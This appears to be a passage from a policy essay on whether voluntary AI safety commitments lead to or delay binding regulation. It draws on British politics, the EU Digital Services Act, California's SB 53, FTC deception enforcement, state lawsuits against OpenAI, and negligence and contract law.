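The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether laws failed to pass as a result. In real politics, campaigners respond to companies' claims, and an accident can revive demand for rules, as the Hugging Face break-in did this summer. The finding about whole industries also suggests that the White House accord will weaken demand for regulation less than its signatories might hope, because Microsoft did not sign it and any new developer would have to join it.

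*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the regulator administrative costs but delays the outcome, because each side has a reason to wait and see whether another will act first. When the regulator is inactive, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists, but when it is active, they do so to head off public rules, which helps the companies. On this model, activists should be most suspicious of a voluntary scheme that appears just as a government is preparing to act.

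### Britain's missing bill

Britain has delayed regulation, though voluntary testing is only part of the explanation. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, December 2025) criticised the government for still not having introduced a bill, and blamed competing priorities.

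A year later there is still no bill. In September 2026, more than 20 countries backed a declaration led by Finland that called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted Britain to sign, said in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the government would want to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute. If he is right, voluntary access has given the government a reason not to legislate.

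On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal that day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

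There are reasonable arguments for this order, since Britain is a modest share of the market and a developer facing an awkward British rule could launch elsewhere first. But the plan makes the bill wait for an agreement that may never come. According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Ministers also disagree. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

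The AI Security Institute is also the best British evidence that voluntary review prepares for regulation. It employs people who know how to test frontier models, as few governments do, and the writer in LabourList wants it to become the regulator. Without the years of voluntary testing, a British regulator would have to recruit its experts after the law had passed.

### What the law has taken from voluntary practice

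The Global Network Initiative (GNI) says two examples from Europe validate five years of its advocacy for linking voluntary and compulsory schemes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to society, including to fundamental rights, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, based both its first assessment under the Act and its GNI assessment on a 2020 human rights impact assessment and a 2024 one on children's rights. Google added the Act's requirements to a risk process that GNI's principles had already influenced.

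This evidence shows that voluntary work made compliance cheaper for two companies, but not that GNI shaped the Act or that either company's assessments were good. Several companies also told their assessors that steps they had taken to obey European law had strengthened their GNI work. A company that the law already requires to do this work has less reason to leave GNI.

Safety frameworks are a stronger example because the law adopted the idea itself. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 built frameworks into the law only about two years after the first one appeared. Legislators could examine existing frameworks and require similar ones, instead of inventing a document without knowing whether it made sense.

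But SB 53 kept the weakness of the voluntary system. Companies still set their own thresholds, so the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to hold back dangerous models. Nobody needed to lobby for this, because legislators copied practices that already suited the companies, but people who fear that companies will write the rules can fairly cite it.

Three months after the first companies made the American pledges of 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Sullivan code lasted longer as law because Congress had put its version in a statute.

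### Why self-policing works better near a regulator

A voluntary scheme may depend on the law even while the law borrows from it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's offer to reduce penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these plants then kept their commitments.

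Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article about the study, Short adds that activists can supply "another set of eyeballs".

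LBC reports that British officials have told developers to expect legislation if they are not open about new models. Based on Short and Toffel's evidence, frequent inspection would improve the quality of that openness more than the threat would. However, managers at frontier developers may not respond as chemical plant managers did, and the plants were already subject to a law.

Toffel and Short's working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but neither appeared among plants with worse ones. An agency that exempted every signatory of a voluntary accord from inspection would also exempt those with worse records, the group in which the study found no drop in pollution events. After the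 incidents of 2026, few frontier developers could claim a clean record.

### Breaking a public promise

A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force without a new statute, because breaking it can count as deceiving consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

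Voluntary commitments can lead to binding obligations, as they did for Google. The company claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a set of privacy principles agreed with the EU that American companies could adopt voluntarily. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had violated those principles and its own privacy policy by using Gmail users' information to launch a social network called Buzz. Google settled and had to accept independent privacy audits for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had broken the settlement by misleading Safari users about tracking.

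The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, and can then fine the company for breaking it. An AI developer that broke a safety promise would thus probably face compulsory audits before a large fine, and the audits might be more useful.

The FTC has not yet brought such a case against a frontier developer. In 2024 it acted against Evolv, which makes AI-powered security scanners, for exaggerating how well they detected weapons, but that case concerned a product's performance. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, a senior official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigation covers unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI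 Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it had been under way for months, so the accord neither caused nor stopped it.

In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency requested marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards, which suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies said with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November, it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

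An FTC case based on the accord would be difficult. It is easy to establish whether a company has hired an auditor, but the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether its controls are "robust", as the accord requires. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, but few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's audit committee, and Hugging Face was not misled into buying anything.

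The FTC's priorities also change with its leadership. In July it proposed treating secretly steering a model's answers towards goals other than accuracy as deception by the company. AI Central's *The Hidden Agenda* explains that these goals included compliance with state anti-discrimination laws and the political views of staff. Clear and persistent disclosure to users would be a defence. The rule could help expose a chatbot that quietly follows a government's line, but officials could also use it against a developer whose reviewers had persuaded it to reduce bias.

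States have gone further than the FTC. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is the closest any government has come to enforcing a frontier developer's safety promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Unlike the FTC, California can seek civil penalties for a first violation. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Oregon followed in November with a $2 billion suit that accuses the company of lying to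 parents (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). Parents plainly care whether a chatbot is safe for their children, so the child-safety claims should be easier to prove than a claim about internal controls. No court has decided any of them.

All these laws punish companies for breaking promises but not for making none. A developer's lawyers will notice this and prefer vaguer frameworks. Enforcement could make promises more reliable but also lead companies to promise less, unless a statute sets a minimum that every company has to promise.

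### Contracts and negligence

Contracts are a simpler route to enforcement. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to keep its outside auditor, hand over the reports and pay compensation if it stops. The bank can then sue without having to show that consumers were misled, but only if the contract's wording creates a duty. Workers at factories that supplied Walmart sued it for failing to enforce the code of conduct in its supplier contracts. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2009 because the contracts gave Walmart a right to inspect the factories but no duty to do so. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, obliged the brands to act.

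Contracts mostly protect the people who sign them. Someone harmed by a model they never bought would usually have to sue for negligence and show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A voluntary standard can serve as evidence in such a case. The Cato Institute suggests that courts could in time treat the accord as industry custom and judge all developers by it, including those that never signed. It also suggests that audits would help a court tell recklessness from a true accident.

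But following industry custom does not settle whether a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that had followed the accord could lose in the same way if a jury thought the accord's standards were too low. Courts also usually treat a company's own policy as only evidence of what reasonable care requires, partly because judges do not want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

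Negligence suits require an injured person and a provable cause, and they take years. Their main effect on a developer may come earlier, through insurers and investors who want to know how the company would defend itself. Anthropic has applied to list its shares, and Infobae reports that the company warned in its filing that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Once the shares trade, investors who lose money will also be able to sue over misleading statements about safety.

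Giving these promises more legal weight may make it harder to keep reviewers well informed. The FTC's investigation includes METR, according to a Reuters report relayed by Infobae. If officials can demand what a company told its reviewers, its lawyers will want it to tell reviewers less, which would undercut GNI's main argument for review without penalties. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the Federal Aviation Administration sees the reports. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish pilots, but it can still investigate the same flight with its own evidence.
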